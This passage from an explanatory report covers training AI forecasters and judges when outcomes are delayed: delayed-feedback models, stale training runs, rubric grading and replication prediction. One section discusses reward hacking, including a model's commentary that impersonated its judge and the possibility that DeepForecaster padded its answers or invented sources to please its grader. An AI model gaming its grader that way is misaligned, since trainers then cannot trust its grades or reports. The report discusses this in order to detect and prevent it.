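Online advertisers have the same problem on a much larger scale. They want to predict whether someone who clicks on an advertisement will buy something, but the purchase may come up to a month later. In data from the advertising company Criteo, 30% of purchases and similar actions came within an hour of the click, according to *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020). Advertisers cannot wait a month to learn from the rest, because their advertisements and customers may have changed by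 then.

In *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, Chapelle (2014) proposed training two models together. One predicts the probability *p* that the purchase will ever happen, and the other predicts how long it will take if it does. The waiting time follows an exponential distribution with rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ* days. Both *p* and *λ* can depend on the user and the advertisement.

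Safari, Altman and Loughin (2017), in *Display advertising*, set out the mathematics. Training looks for the values that maximize the total of these terms over all clicks:

Purchase after *d* days: ln p + ln λ − λd

No purchase yet after *a* days: ln(1 − p + p · e^(−λa))

The formula for pending cases adds the probability that the user will never buy, 1 − *p*, to the probability that the user will buy but has not done so yet, *p* · e^(−λ*a*). Immediately after the click, *a* is zero and the log of this sum is ln 1 = 0, so the case has no effect on training. As the wait grows, the exponential approaches zero and the log approaches ln(1 − *p*), so the case gradually comes to count as a definite "no".

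The chance that a pending case will still become a "yes" is:

p · e^(−λa) / (1 − p + p · e^(−λa))

If a click has a 20% chance of leading to a purchase, and purchases take five days on average, the chance that one is still to come is 17% after one day without a purchase, 3.3% after ten days and 0.06% after 30. After training, the company keeps the model that predicts purchases and discards the one that predicts delays, as *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) explains.

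The same method can repair the example with 1,000 questions. Suppose trainers know from older questions that a quarter of the events that happen within a year do so in the first three months. Each pending question then contributes ln(1 − 0.25p), and the part of the total that depends on *p* is:

75 · ln p + 925 · ln(1 − 0.25p)

This is highest at *p* = 0.3, the correct answer. In this simple case, the method amounts to dividing the 7.5% seen so far by the 25% of events that should have happened by now. Safari and colleagues used a general version of this shortcut because Chapelle's model is slow to fit. They fit an ordinary model that treated pending cases as "no", then corrected its estimates for the delay.

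### What the repair assumes

The correction depends on knowing how long events take. In the example, the 75 outcomes from the first three months fit equally well with a 30% chance spread over a year and with a 7.5% chance spread over three months. Advertisers can learn the delays from older clicks that have passed the 30-day limit. Developers of an AI judge have no such record for a new kind of question, so they need to wait for some complete outcomes or assume how long the delays are.

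Chapelle's exponential distribution is one such assumption, and it is often wrong. Yoshikawa and Imai (2018), in *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction*, note that real delays are often periodic and that their pattern varies between cases. They estimated the distribution's shape from the data instead, which improved predictions on real advertising data. Training AI judges would probably require something similar, because court rulings, elections and budget votes follow calendars.

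Delays can also change. *Capturing Conversion Rate Fluctuation during Sales Promotions* (2023) points out that these methods often assume that delays follow the same pattern in training and in use. If the 300 events in the example all happened in the first six months, 150 would resolve in the first three. Trainers who still expected only a quarter to resolve by then would estimate a 60% chance instead of 30%.

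Another method suits models that train continuously. *Follow the Prophet* (2021) describes labelling every case "no" immediately and adding a second copy labelled "yes" if the event happens. By the end of the year, the example would have 1,000 "no" labels and 300 "yes" labels, so a judge trained on them would predict 23%. Trainers can recover the 30% by dividing the "yes" labels by the "no" labels. But for most of the year, the judge would be learning mainly from temporary "no" labels, so the method works better for delays of hours than months.

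### How much a pending label is worth

*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) uses simulations to compare ways of handling pending labels. "Yes" and "no" labels arrived at different speeds, and 71% arrived in time for training. Learners that discarded pending cases or counted them as "no" stopped improving at an error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best achievable. Two methods that corrected for the delay removed nearly all of this excess error. The better one replaced each missing label with its probability of being "yes", like the 24.3% in the table above. However, it used the true distribution of delays, which real trainers would have to estimate.

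Gaikwad also shows that a missing label can be informative. If "yes" outcomes usually arrive quickly, a long wait suggests "no". In simulations where half of the labels always arrived in time, a learner needed 3,200 examples to get within one percentage point of the best achievable error when the delays were uninformative, and 1,600 when they were highly informative.

Gaikwad measures this as the share of the information in the final labels that trainers already have. In the example with 1,000 questions, the share is about 16% after three months, 35% after six and 60% after nine. Trainers can therefore start early, but after three months they have less than a quarter of the information they would have after a full year.

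Trainers sometimes do better to wait than to take the earliest label available. If early reports are often wrong and data collection must end on a fixed date, waiting makes each label more reliable but leaves time to collect fewer. In one of Gaikwad's simulations, immediate labels led to an excess error of 6.8 percentage points, a moderate wait reduced it to almost zero, and longer waits increased it again.

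It can also be worth paying to get some labels sooner. Gaikwad's best strategy was to pay for labels in cases where plausible models disagreed and the label was likely to be late. A person could look up many of the outcomes that FutureWorld's programs failed to find, although paying can't speed up events such as elections.

Censoring is most harmful when a model's predictions affect what its trainers see next. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) studies demand forecasts. A supplier that runs out learns only that demand was higher than its stock. If it ignores those days, it underestimates demand, orders less and runs out more often. An AI judge could fall into a similar cycle if trainers used its forecasts to decide which questions to keep following.

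### Why stored runs go stale

Even when the outcome arrives and is correct, the stored run comes from an older version of the model. In FutureWorld, the model answers Tuesday's questions at 20:00, half an hour before it is trained on Monday's runs. The model has already changed by the time the rewards for Tuesday's runs arrive on Wednesday, so each update uses runs that are one update old.

This matters because reinforcement learning improves a model by comparing responses it currently tends to give. Old runs may contain mistakes the model no longer makes and lack its new ones. The same problem occurs in ordinary training when some computers generate responses while others update the model. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures a response's age by the number of updates since the version of the model that wrote it.

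The standard correction is to multiply each response's effect on training by an importance weight:

Weight = probability of the response under the current model / probability under the old model

Suppose the old model forecast 40% in four-fifths of its runs and 80% in the rest, while the current model gives each forecast half of the time. The weights are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the 40% forecast and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for the 80% forecast. If the event happens, the rewards are −0.36 and −0.04, respectively. The old runs average −0.296 without the weights and −0.20 with them, which matches the current model's average reward.

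The weights can become enormous for long responses, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words). If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the current model, the weight is about 21,000, and that one response dominates the update.

Trainers therefore limit the weights, but this reintroduces some bias. He and colleagues suggest limiting the average weight of the responses to each question instead of limiting each weight separately. Suppose four responses have weights of 0.4, 0.6, 1.0 and 3.0, and the limit is 1.2. One existing method would drop the last response. Theirs multiplies all four weights by 0.96, which lowers the average from 1.25 to 1.2 and keeps their relative sizes the same. In their experiments, their method worked better than the other stable methods when delays were long.

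Other researchers adjust the limits to the age of the data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that a fixed limit becomes less reliable as responses get older, and proposes tighter limits for older responses. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes ageing while a response is being written from ageing in storage. Its method rejects the stalest responses first, and how many it rejects depends on how full the storage is.

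With the right correction, a moderate delay need not do much harm. *GAC* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on responses 16 updates old. The model averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh responses. Models trained with other corrections scored four to five points lower. With responses 32 updates old, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but the paper's method remained stable.

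Strict age limits on runs would be a poor choice when outcomes are delayed. He et al. note that rejecting responses that take too long can bias training towards short ones. Similarly, if trainers reject runs more than a month old, the judge will learn only from questions that resolve within a month.

The delays in these experiments are also much shorter than those of many real outcomes. If an outcome takes a year, the developers may have replaced the model by then, and its old reasoning would be of little use for training the new one. They can still give the new model the saved question and evidence and reward its forecast immediately, but this is training on past questions, with the same risk of leakage.

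### What delay costs in theory

In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (2013), Joulani, György and Szepesvári analysed how much delay slows learning. They measured this by regret, the difference between the learner's total reward and what the best fixed strategy would have received. The slowdown depends on whether the outcomes are stochastic, meaning independent draws from an unchanging distribution, or adversarial, meaning they can follow any pattern, including the worst one for the learner.

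In the stochastic case, the delay adds a fixed amount to the regret:

Regret with delay ≤ regret without delay + Σ ΔᵢGᵢ

Here Δᵢ is how much worse option *i* is on average than the best option, and Gᵢ is the expected maximum number of outcomes pending at once for option *i*. When an option's outcomes all come from the same distribution, their order does not matter, so the learner can store them and use them as needed. It only wastes some choices while it waits.

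In the adversarial case, an old outcome may be no guide to the next one. Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the learner, and each copy makes another prediction only after it has received the outcome of its last one. If *G* outcomes are pending at the busiest time, this takes *G* + 1 copies. Let f(n) be the most regret a single copy can have over *n* rounds without delay. Then:

Regret with delay ≤ (G + 1) · f(n/(G + 1))

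Suppose f(n) is √n, the delay is 99 rounds, and the two options differ by 0.1 per round on average. The table shows the largest regret these formulas allow.

| Rounds | No delay | Stochastic, with delay | Adversarial, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 110 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10,000 |

The effect of delay becomes negligible over time in the stochastic case, but in the adversarial case the regret stays ten times as high because each of the 100 copies learns from only 1% of the outcomes.

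A simulation in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) fits the stochastic result. Across 50,000 rounds, delays averaging up to 1,000 rounds increased one learning method's accuracy regret by at most 0.05 points.

The stochastic result requires the delay to be independent of the outcome, which fails when "yes" can arrive at any time but "no" only at the deadline. Trainers therefore have to correct for censoring before relying on the result. Researchers have proved that the extra loss from delay in the adversarial case is unavoidable even when the learner can see how every option would have done, as in forecasting, where an outcome shows how any probability would have scored.

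Most forecasting questions fall between the two cases. Next-day temperatures come from a fairly stable distribution, while rapid change has hurt forecasts of AI progress. A judge of debates is closer to the adversarial case, because the debaters adapt to its errors while the outcomes are pending.

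## Grading the reasoning before the event resolves

Trainers can avoid waiting for an outcome by having a second model grade how well a forecaster researched and reasoned. The grade arrives within minutes, even for a question about 2050. But because it comes from another model, it can contain the kind of systematic error that outcomes are supposed to correct.

### Luck and sound reasoning

On September 2, 2026, an AI agent researched whether Campbell's, the soup company, would announce adjusted earnings of more than 39 cents a share the next day. Some sources put the analysts' average estimate at 39 cents and others at 40. Analysts had been lowering their estimates, but the company's own guidance implied about 42 cents. The agent estimated a 34% chance. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.44 if Campbell's reports 40 cents and 0.12 if it reports 39, even though the research is the same in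 both cases.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) use this run to illustrate their system in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. They argue that training on outcomes alone rewards lucky guesses and punishes sound forecasts when something unlikely happens. If an event occurs, an agent that rightly gave it a 5% chance has a squared error of 0.90, while one that carelessly said 90% has an error of only 0.01. Outcomes also cannot distinguish between runs that reach the same forecast, so an agent that reached 34% by mistakenly reading a competitor's accounts would have received the same reward.

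Over many questions, though, outcomes do reward good forecasting. Ye and colleagues prove that if no outcomes leak, a model that earns the highest possible expected reward is also the best possible forecaster given its evidence. A model that habitually reads the wrong company's accounts will eventually earn less reward, but this may take a long time. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, warns that outcome rewards can also encourage models to fall back on base rates or rationalize whatever happened. Rewards based on market prices arrive more often, but they replace some of the noise in outcomes with traders' mistakes.

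### What 150 checked runs can show

Chai and colleagues collected 150 runs by leading AI agents on 30 open Polymarket questions and checked the runs by hand for reasoning errors. The agents often overstated evidence, reasoned illogically or changed their probabilities without good reason. Runs with errors predicted the correct outcome about as often as runs without them, so Chai and colleagues conclude that one cannot detect errors in the reasoning process from outcomes.

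The sample is too small for such a strong conclusion. If half of the runs had errors and 70% of all forecasts were right, the 95% confidence interval for the gap in accuracy between flawed and clean runs would extend about 15 percentage points either way, even if the 150 runs were independent. A study would need nearly 1,400 independent runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 70% and 65%. The runs also share just 30 outcomes, so if the errors were concentrated on certain questions, the evidence would be closer to 30 observations than to 150. Comparing flawed and clean runs on the same question would reduce this problem.

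Counting right and wrong predictions would also miss an error that raises a forecast from 60% to 95%. If the event does not happen, both forecasts count as wrong, but the error raises the Brier score from 0.36 to 0.90.

Taken literally, the result would undermine the case for grading reasoning, because if flawed reasoning led to equally good forecasts, removing the flaws would not improve them. Grading reasoning makes sense only if flaws make forecasts worse in ways that a few outcomes are too noisy to show.

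### How DeepForecaster grades its research

Chai and colleagues trained DeepForecaster, a forecasting agent with 35 billion parameters built on Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6. The agent searches the web until it has followed one line of inquiry, then updates a notebook with its current probabilities, its reasons, the evidence, its past searches and what to look up next. The software then deletes the raw search results, and the agent continues with only the question and the notebook. Each stretch of work between notebook updates is a segment.

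Another language model, GLM-5.2, grades each segment without knowing the outcome. It uses a rubric, or marking scheme, with five parts:

| Part | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Search | Searches that could change the forecast, cover the main unknowns and stop once results repeat |
| Evidence | Reliable, current sources about the right event, with repeated reports not counted twice |
| Inference | Facts kept apart from assumptions, and serious attention to other scenarios |
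| Probability | A defensible basis for the number, and changes in proportion to new evidence |
| History | An accurate notebook that keeps the counterevidence and helps with the next segment |

Each part has three criteria worth 0, 1 or 2 points each, for a maximum of six. A segment whose five parts score 5, 4, 4, 3 and 6 receives a reward of 22/30, or about 0.73. A fatal error replaces the whole reward with −1. Fatal errors are inventing a fact, distorting the notebook, drifting to a different event or date, using a leaked outcome, and giving invalid probabilities.

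The judge's instructions forbid it from making its own forecast. It assesses whether the agent's forecast follows from the evidence the agent found, and it can give full marks for leaving a forecast unchanged when the agent found nothing new.

Grading segments separately also improves credit assignment, because a bad argument gets a low grade even if the run ends in a good forecast.

The model first learned to imitate 4,730 segments of research that GLM-5.2 had checked for invented or contradictory claims, whether or not the final forecasts were right. Chai and colleagues then trained it with reinforcement learning on 680 questions, using the rubric. They trained one version with GRPO and another with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of with the rewards from other runs on the same question.

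### What training on the rubric achieved

The table gives Brier scores on 229 ForecastBench questions and on 126 Polymarket questions from August 31 to September 5, 2026. (For the two rubric-trained versions without a notebook, the Polymarket scores follow from their reported distance to the market price.)

| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With notebook | not submitted in time | 0.193 |
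| With notebook and imitation | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| With notebook, imitation and rubric (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| With notebook, imitation and rubric (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Rubric only (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| Rubric only (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market price | not reported | 0.134 |

On ForecastBench, almost all of the improvement came with the rubric. On Polymarket, the notebook and the imitation stage improved the score by 0.059, and PPO with the rubric added only 0.015. If two versions' forecasts typically differ by 15 percentage points, the standard error over 126 questions is roughly 0.01, so the 0.015 gain could be luck. The 0.041 gain on ForecastBench is harder to explain as luck, but the questions there all come from one round, so they are not fully independent.

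After rubric training, the PPO version put 97 of 126 Polymarket forecasts on the right side of 50%, compared with 98 before, so the gain came from better probabilities. All 26 of its forecasts made with more than 90% confidence were correct, which is encouraging, but a forecaster who is right 90% of the time would also get 26 in a row right about 6% of the time.

DeepForecaster also did better on Polymarket than its own judge, which scored 0.174 without a notebook. A model may therefore be able to grade research that leads to better forecasts than its own. However, the agents could look up market prices, and one run relied on a Polymarket price. Always submitting the market price would have scored better than any of the agents did.

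Chai and colleagues used the rubric for all their reinforcement learning and did not train a control version on outcomes, so their experiment cannot show how the two methods compare from the same starting model. A control would have been feasible, since the training questions that the researchers wrote themselves resolved within three to seven days.

### When a grade is better than an outcome

Chai and colleagues do give a mathematical argument for grading segments. Let R be the reward a run eventually gets from the outcome. Let V₀ be the expected value of R before a segment and V₁ its expected value afterwards. Trainers could then credit the segment in either of two ways:

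Credit from the outcome = R − V₀

Credit from an ideal grade = V₁ − V₀

Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score and V₀ is −0.20. Evidence found in the segment justifies a forecast of 80%, which raises the expected reward to −0.16, so the ideal grade is +0.04. If the event happens, R is −0.04 and the credit from the outcome is +0.16. If it does not, R is −0.64 and the credit is −0.44. Weighted by their 80% and 20% chances, the two credits average to the ideal +0.04, but their standard deviation is 0.24, six times the amount the trainers want to measure.

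The variance theorem states this for a training update in general. Let *z* be the direction in which the update would make the segment's text more likely. Then:

Variance with ideal grade = variance with outcome − average of ‖z‖² · Var(R | everything up to the end of the segment)

The last term is the luck that remains after the segment, including what later research will find. An ideal grade removes this term without changing the average update. The theorem covers each segment separately, but the variance for a whole run also depends on how the segments' updates are correlated.

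All of this requires the grade to be calibrated to the eventual reward, meaning that it equals V₁ − V₀, the change in expected reward. Chai and colleagues present this as a theoretical target, and their rubric does not measure it directly. Under the rubric, a careful search that finds nothing might score 0.9 even though the expected reward has barely changed, while a careless search that happens to find the decisive document might score 0.4.

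An imperfect grade can be better than an outcome if its error is smaller than the noise it removes. In the example, a grade that is always too low by 0.10 has a smaller typical error than a single outcome, which has a standard deviation of 0.24. But a constant error does not average out, so the average outcome over six similar questions is already more accurate than the grade. If the constant error were only 0.02, the average outcome would need about 144 questions to match the grade's accuracy. An error of −0.10 also turns the correct credit of +0.04 into −0.06, so training would discourage useful research no matter how many questions the trainers added.

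Trainers therefore still need outcomes to calibrate the fast judge. They can grade the research on questions that later resolve, estimate how the grades relate to the final scores, and adjust the rubric's weights. (A small sample of outcomes may be enough to correct many cheap grades.)

Agreement between judges cannot replace checking their grades against outcomes. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compared rubric grades with answers that software could mark as right or wrong. Grades averaged 72.2% for runs with the right answer and 45.8% for runs with a wrong answer. The four judges agreed closely, with an average correlation of 0.93, but their combined grade was only modestly associated with success.

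### Echo and the search for a rubric that matches outcomes

One way to use outcomes in grading is to show them to the grader. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (2026) argues that a grader without them has to criticize everything that could be better, including matters of style, while one that sees the result can trace a failure to its cause. Showing the result is sensible when a program crashes, but in forecasting it risks hindsight bias. The grader may look for a mistake in a sound 10% forecast just because the event happened.

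The start-up UniPat AI reports a method that avoids this by using outcomes to choose the rubric but not to grade individual forecasts. Its forecasting system, Echo, uses a model called EchoZ-1.0. In a press release, UniPat AI (2026) explains that it scores models' reasoning with candidate rubrics, then compares the scores with the models' Elo ratings, which are calculated from head-to-head comparisons based on real outcomes. The company favors rubrics whose scores match these ratings more closely.

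Machine Heart, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *Echo* that language models write candidate rubrics and refine them separately for each subject. The goal is to maximize the rank correlation, which is 1 when both methods put the models being graded in the same order. UniPat AI's rubric for politics has 20 parts, including one that rewards noticing when an expected event has not happened and another for distinguishing what politicians post from what they do.

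Neither account gives the correlations, the number of rubrics tried, or results on models or questions outside the search. These details matter because a long search can find a good match by chance. If the search used only the 12 models on UniPat AI's leaderboard, the best of 100 worthless rubrics would typically have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the ratings, and the best of 1,000 about 0.8.

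Even if a rubric's scores correlate with forecast accuracy across models, the rubric might not help with training, which usually compares several runs by one model. Stronger models may write more orderly reports, for example. A rubric that rewards orderliness would then rank the models correctly but be little help in picking the best of one model's runs.

UniPat AI also cites EchoZ's first place on the company's own leaderboard as evidence. In March 2026, EchoZ was rated 1034.2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 1032.2. On the usual Elo scale, a two-point lead means winning 50.3% of comparisons. Others can check the ranking because the company has published its questions and forecasts, but the ranking doesn't show how much the rubric contributed. As with DeepForecaster, measuring that would require a version of the same model trained on outcomes.

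### Outcome and process rewards on other tasks

Researchers have made such comparisons in fields where answers are available immediately. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught language models to analyse chess positions and choose a move. One version received a reward for finding the best move. Another also received a process reward (a reward for intermediate steps) when claims in its analysis matched a chess engine's. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B.

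| Training | Found the best move | Error in stated chances of winning | Chose the move its own analysis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 21.2% | 0.310 | 96.1% |
| Plus outcome reward | 53.4% | 0.452 | 72.1% |
| Plus outcome and process rewards | 53.6% | 0.218 | 97.8% |

The outcome reward made the moves much better but the analysis worse. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in school mathematics. Worse analysis would be a serious problem for an AI judge whose explanations people rely on. But the process reward hardly improved the choice of moves, and it needed an engine to check each claim. No engine can check a forecaster's claim that sanctions make a ceasefire more likely.

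Leaving out process rewards can also make a model's answers worse. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) varied the mix of rewards on logic puzzles. With outcome rewards alone, models became worse than before reinforcement learning at abductive puzzles, which involve working back from observations to an explanation. Giving the reasoning steps 20% of the reward weight reversed the decline.

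Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in favour of outcomes in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a judge to read a solution, mark each step as right or wrong, and decide whether the final answer was correct. Only the decision about the final answer affected the reward. After training on 3,200 solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on a test of finding the first mistake in a mathematical solution, on which GPT-5.4 scored 79.4. The judge had learned to check steps because this helped it predict the outcome.

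Fan and colleagues also derive a minimum for how much a judge's reasoning must reveal about the steps:

Information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

Here A is the uncertainty about the outcome before the judge reasons, B is the uncertainty implied by the judge's error rate, and C is the uncertainty that would remain if the judge knew exactly which steps were right. If half of the solutions are correct, A is 1 bit. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, B is 0.47 bits. In mathematics the steps nearly determine the answer, so C might be 0.1 bits, and the minimum is then 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits.

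Forecasting is much less favourable. Suppose even someone who knew which steps were right would predict the outcome correctly only 80% of the time. Then B and C are both at least 0.72 bits, and the minimum falls below zero and guarantees nothing. Outcome training could still teach a judge of forecasts to check reasoning, but would probably need far more examples. The gains were already smaller on tasks where AI agents used tools, with the same model improving from 43.7% to 49.1%.

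### Learning to please the rubric

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that process rewards are also easier to exploit than outcomes if trainers specify them badly. A well-written paragraph may raise a forecaster's grade for reasoning, but it cannot change next month's inflation figure. In an extreme case from the mathematics game, Alice's commentary impersonated the judge.

DeepForecaster instructs its judge not to reward length, self-praise, language borrowed from the rubric, or the number of searches. The score of −1 for fatal errors is a stronger protection. Suppose an honest segment earns 0.73 and an invented source would raise that to 0.90 if undetected. Inventing the source increases the expected score only if the judge catches it less than about 9% of the time. But the penalty has no effect on kinds of invention that the judge reliably misses.

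The notebook creates another weakness in the grading. Because the software deletes old search results, the judge has to accept the notebook's existing contents as valid and grade only what is new. If the judge misses an invented fact when it is added, later segments can build on it without penalty.

There is no direct evidence that DeepForecaster learned to exploit its judge, but some results could be signs of it. Responses became 14% longer with PPO and 24% longer with GRPO, which could reflect either better reasoning or text that only makes the reasoning look thorough. In the GRPO version's ForecastBench runs, average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% between the first and last notebook entries, while the Brier score worsened slightly from 0.176 to 0.183. When PPO used the rubric without the notebook or the imitation stage, the Polymarket score worsened from 0.221 to 0.238. Exploitation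 could explain this result, but so could the coarser reward, since this version received only one grade per run.

Trainers can check whether a model is learning to exploit the judge by comparing grades with outcomes throughout training. If grades keep rising while Brier scores on newly resolved questions stop improving, it probably is. The check is slow, and it covers only questions that resolve during training. It could miss a model that learns to write convincing but worthless arguments about 2050 while its forecasts for next week keep improving.

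## Predicting which published studies replicate

An AI judge of scientific papers can learn from replications, in which researchers test a published claim on new data. But replications are slow and expensive, and most published studies never get one.

In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, started the Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE) programme to find out whether people and machines could predict replication results. According to The New York Times (2026), the manager who proposed it wanted a kind of credit score for science, so that policymakers would know which findings they could rely on.

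### How well people and machines did in SCORE

The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) describes a project in which researchers took claims from 3,900 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 social and behavioural science journals. Two teams collected predictions from people, three teams built automated systems, and other researchers repeated some of the studies.

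The two human teams used different methods. In the repliCATS project, people judged each claim in two rounds as part of a structured group discussion. The team then combined their answers with 38 different formulas, according to *repliCATS-SCORE*, which describes the data. Replication Markets used surveys and prediction markets. (This is the project that adopted surrogate scoring.)

The outcomes took years to arrive. Gordon (2021) helped collect the market forecasts for a doctoral thesis, *Estimating credibility of science claims*, but could not report their accuracy because COVID-19 had delayed the replications until 2022. The main results came out on April 1, 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers replicated, meaning the new study found a statistically significant effect with the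 same pattern as the original. The effects were also much smaller, with a median correlation of 0.10 in the replications compared with 0.25 in the original studies.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, checked the human forecasts against 37 replications. Replication Markets correctly predicted a median of 73% of the outcomes (range 68% to 76%), and repliCATS a median of 68% (range 59% to 78%). Both teams had a median discrimination of 0.76, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

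With only 37 claims, the 95% confidence interval around 73% runs from about 59% to 87%, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better. The Center for Open Science quotes the highest figures, 76% and 78%, but the best of many scores on the same 37 claims is partly due to luck. The New York Times also reports that experts were right about three-quarters of the time, but on 132 replications rather than 37 claims.

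None of the three automated systems could consistently tell which claims would replicate.

### Why matching human opinion was not enough

The machine teams had many human judgements to learn from but few replication results, so they designed their systems to predict what experts would say. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (2026) that the systems matched the human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

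This is possible even though the human judgements were informative. Let *a* be the correlation between human scores and outcomes, and *b* the correlation between machine scores and human scores. The correlation between machine scores and outcomes can then be anywhere in this range:

ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four earlier replication markets and found a correlation of 0.58 between prices and outcomes. If a machine's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with expert scores that are as accurate as those prices, the machine's correlation with outcomes could be anything from −0.42 to nearly 1. It is certain to be positive only if the squares of the other two correlations add up to more than 1, which here requires the machine's correlation with the expert scores to be above 0.81. For example, experts might trust papers that report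 strong statistical evidence and papers by well-known authors. A machine that learned only to prefer well-known authors would agree with the experts fairly often, but it might be no better than chance at predicting replications.

A related system trained on real outcomes had the same problem, so training on human opinion cannot be the whole explanation. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of software traders trained on 402 replication results. Each trader represents one past study and bets on new claims that resemble it on 41 features, such as statistical evidence, author characteristics and funding. Traders that make money survive and produce slightly altered copies of themselves.

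In April 2023 the researchers tested this market on 30 SCORE claims whose outcomes were not yet public. All the final prices were between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted that every claim would replicate, and 17 did. The average price was 0.67 for claims that replicated and 0.66 for claims that did not. These prices give a Brier score of 0.249, almost the same as the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

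When human researchers traded alongside the software, the average error fell in four of the six fields, but the market was right about only 16 of the 30 claims. One possible reason for the poor results is that 252 of the 402 training examples came from psychology and only five from education, while the test had five claims from each field. These systems are also old by AI standards, so their failure is weak evidence of what current models could do.

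### The Predicting Replicability Challenge

The Center for Open Science then opened the problem to anyone with an automated method in its *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025). Teams received hundreds of past replication results for training. For each new claim, they got its text, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They returned a score from 0 to 1 estimating the chance that the claim would replicate. Each team could submit up to three sets of scores in the first round, and the Center uses the team's best set in its comparisons.

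| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with outcomes | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams with a Brier score below 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Replication rate of top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of bottom-rated fifth | (see above) | 33% | 29% |

In the first round, always answering 50% would have beaten every team. The Center then released the 132 outcomes for training, and in the second round every team beat that baseline. A preprint on these two rounds, also called *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, reports that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% and median discrimination from 0.53 to 0.66.

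New entrants cannot fully explain the improvement, because the scores of all eight returning teams fell from above 0.25 to below it. The new training data probably helped, since the claims in both rounds came from SCORE. But there was no comparison group without these data, and the teams also had time to improve their methods.

A Brier score below 0.25 is weak evidence of skill, because a team that ignored the claims and always answered 52%, the replication rate in the first round, would have scored 0.248 in the second. The Center for Open Science wants models to score consistently below 0.20 before anyone treats them as a solution. But according to the preprint, the top models in the second round matched or beat earlier attempts to predict the same claims, depending on the comparison.

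Many of the SCORE outcomes are now public, so a fair test of newer language models needs fresh replications.

### What changed in the third round

The third round took its claims from a different source, the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. Teams scored 46 claims, of which 41 had finished replications. The models still discriminated between claims, and the replication rate was 32 percentage points higher in the top-rated fifth than in the bottom-rated fifth. However, the Center for Open Science found that calibration was worse than in the second round and that the highest-scored claims replicated much less often than predicted.

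The Center suggests that teams may have relied on the earlier replication rates of 52% and 55%, while the new rate was 46%. This would be an example of drift. Suppose a judge is perfectly calibrated on the old claims, and the only change is that fewer of the new ones replicate. The correct probabilities then follow from the odds:

Correct odds = stated odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

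The combined replication rate in the first two rounds was about 53.5%, or odds of 1.15. A rate of 46% is odds of 0.85, so the judge should multiply its odds by 0.85/1.15, or 0.74. This lowers a forecast of 60% to 53%, 80% to 75%, and 90% to 87%.

Correcting for the lower base rate changes the most confident forecasts only slightly, so it cannot explain a large shortfall among them. The change of source may have mattered more, because signs of a reliable finding in SCORE's papers may be less informative in studies of health behaviour. The shortfall could also be due to chance, since the top-rated fifth contains only about eight claims per team and all 15 teams scored the same 41 claims.

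The fall in the base rate could also be due to chance. With 41 claims, the standard error is about eight percentage points, which is larger than the fall from 53.5% to 46%. The Center would need to test about 177 claims for a fall of that size to reach two standard errors, even if it knew the old rate exactly. SCORE completed replications for only 164 papers. Trainers may therefore not detect a drift in the base rate until long after they have started using the judge.

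Base rates also varied a lot in the four earlier projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled:

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Average market price | Market on the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility Project: Psychology | 40 | 38% | 0.56 | 70% |
| Experimental Economics Replication Project | 18 | 61% | 0.75 | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 (psychology) | 24 | 46% | 0.64 | 75% |
| Social Science Replication Project | 21 | 62% | 0.63 | 86% |

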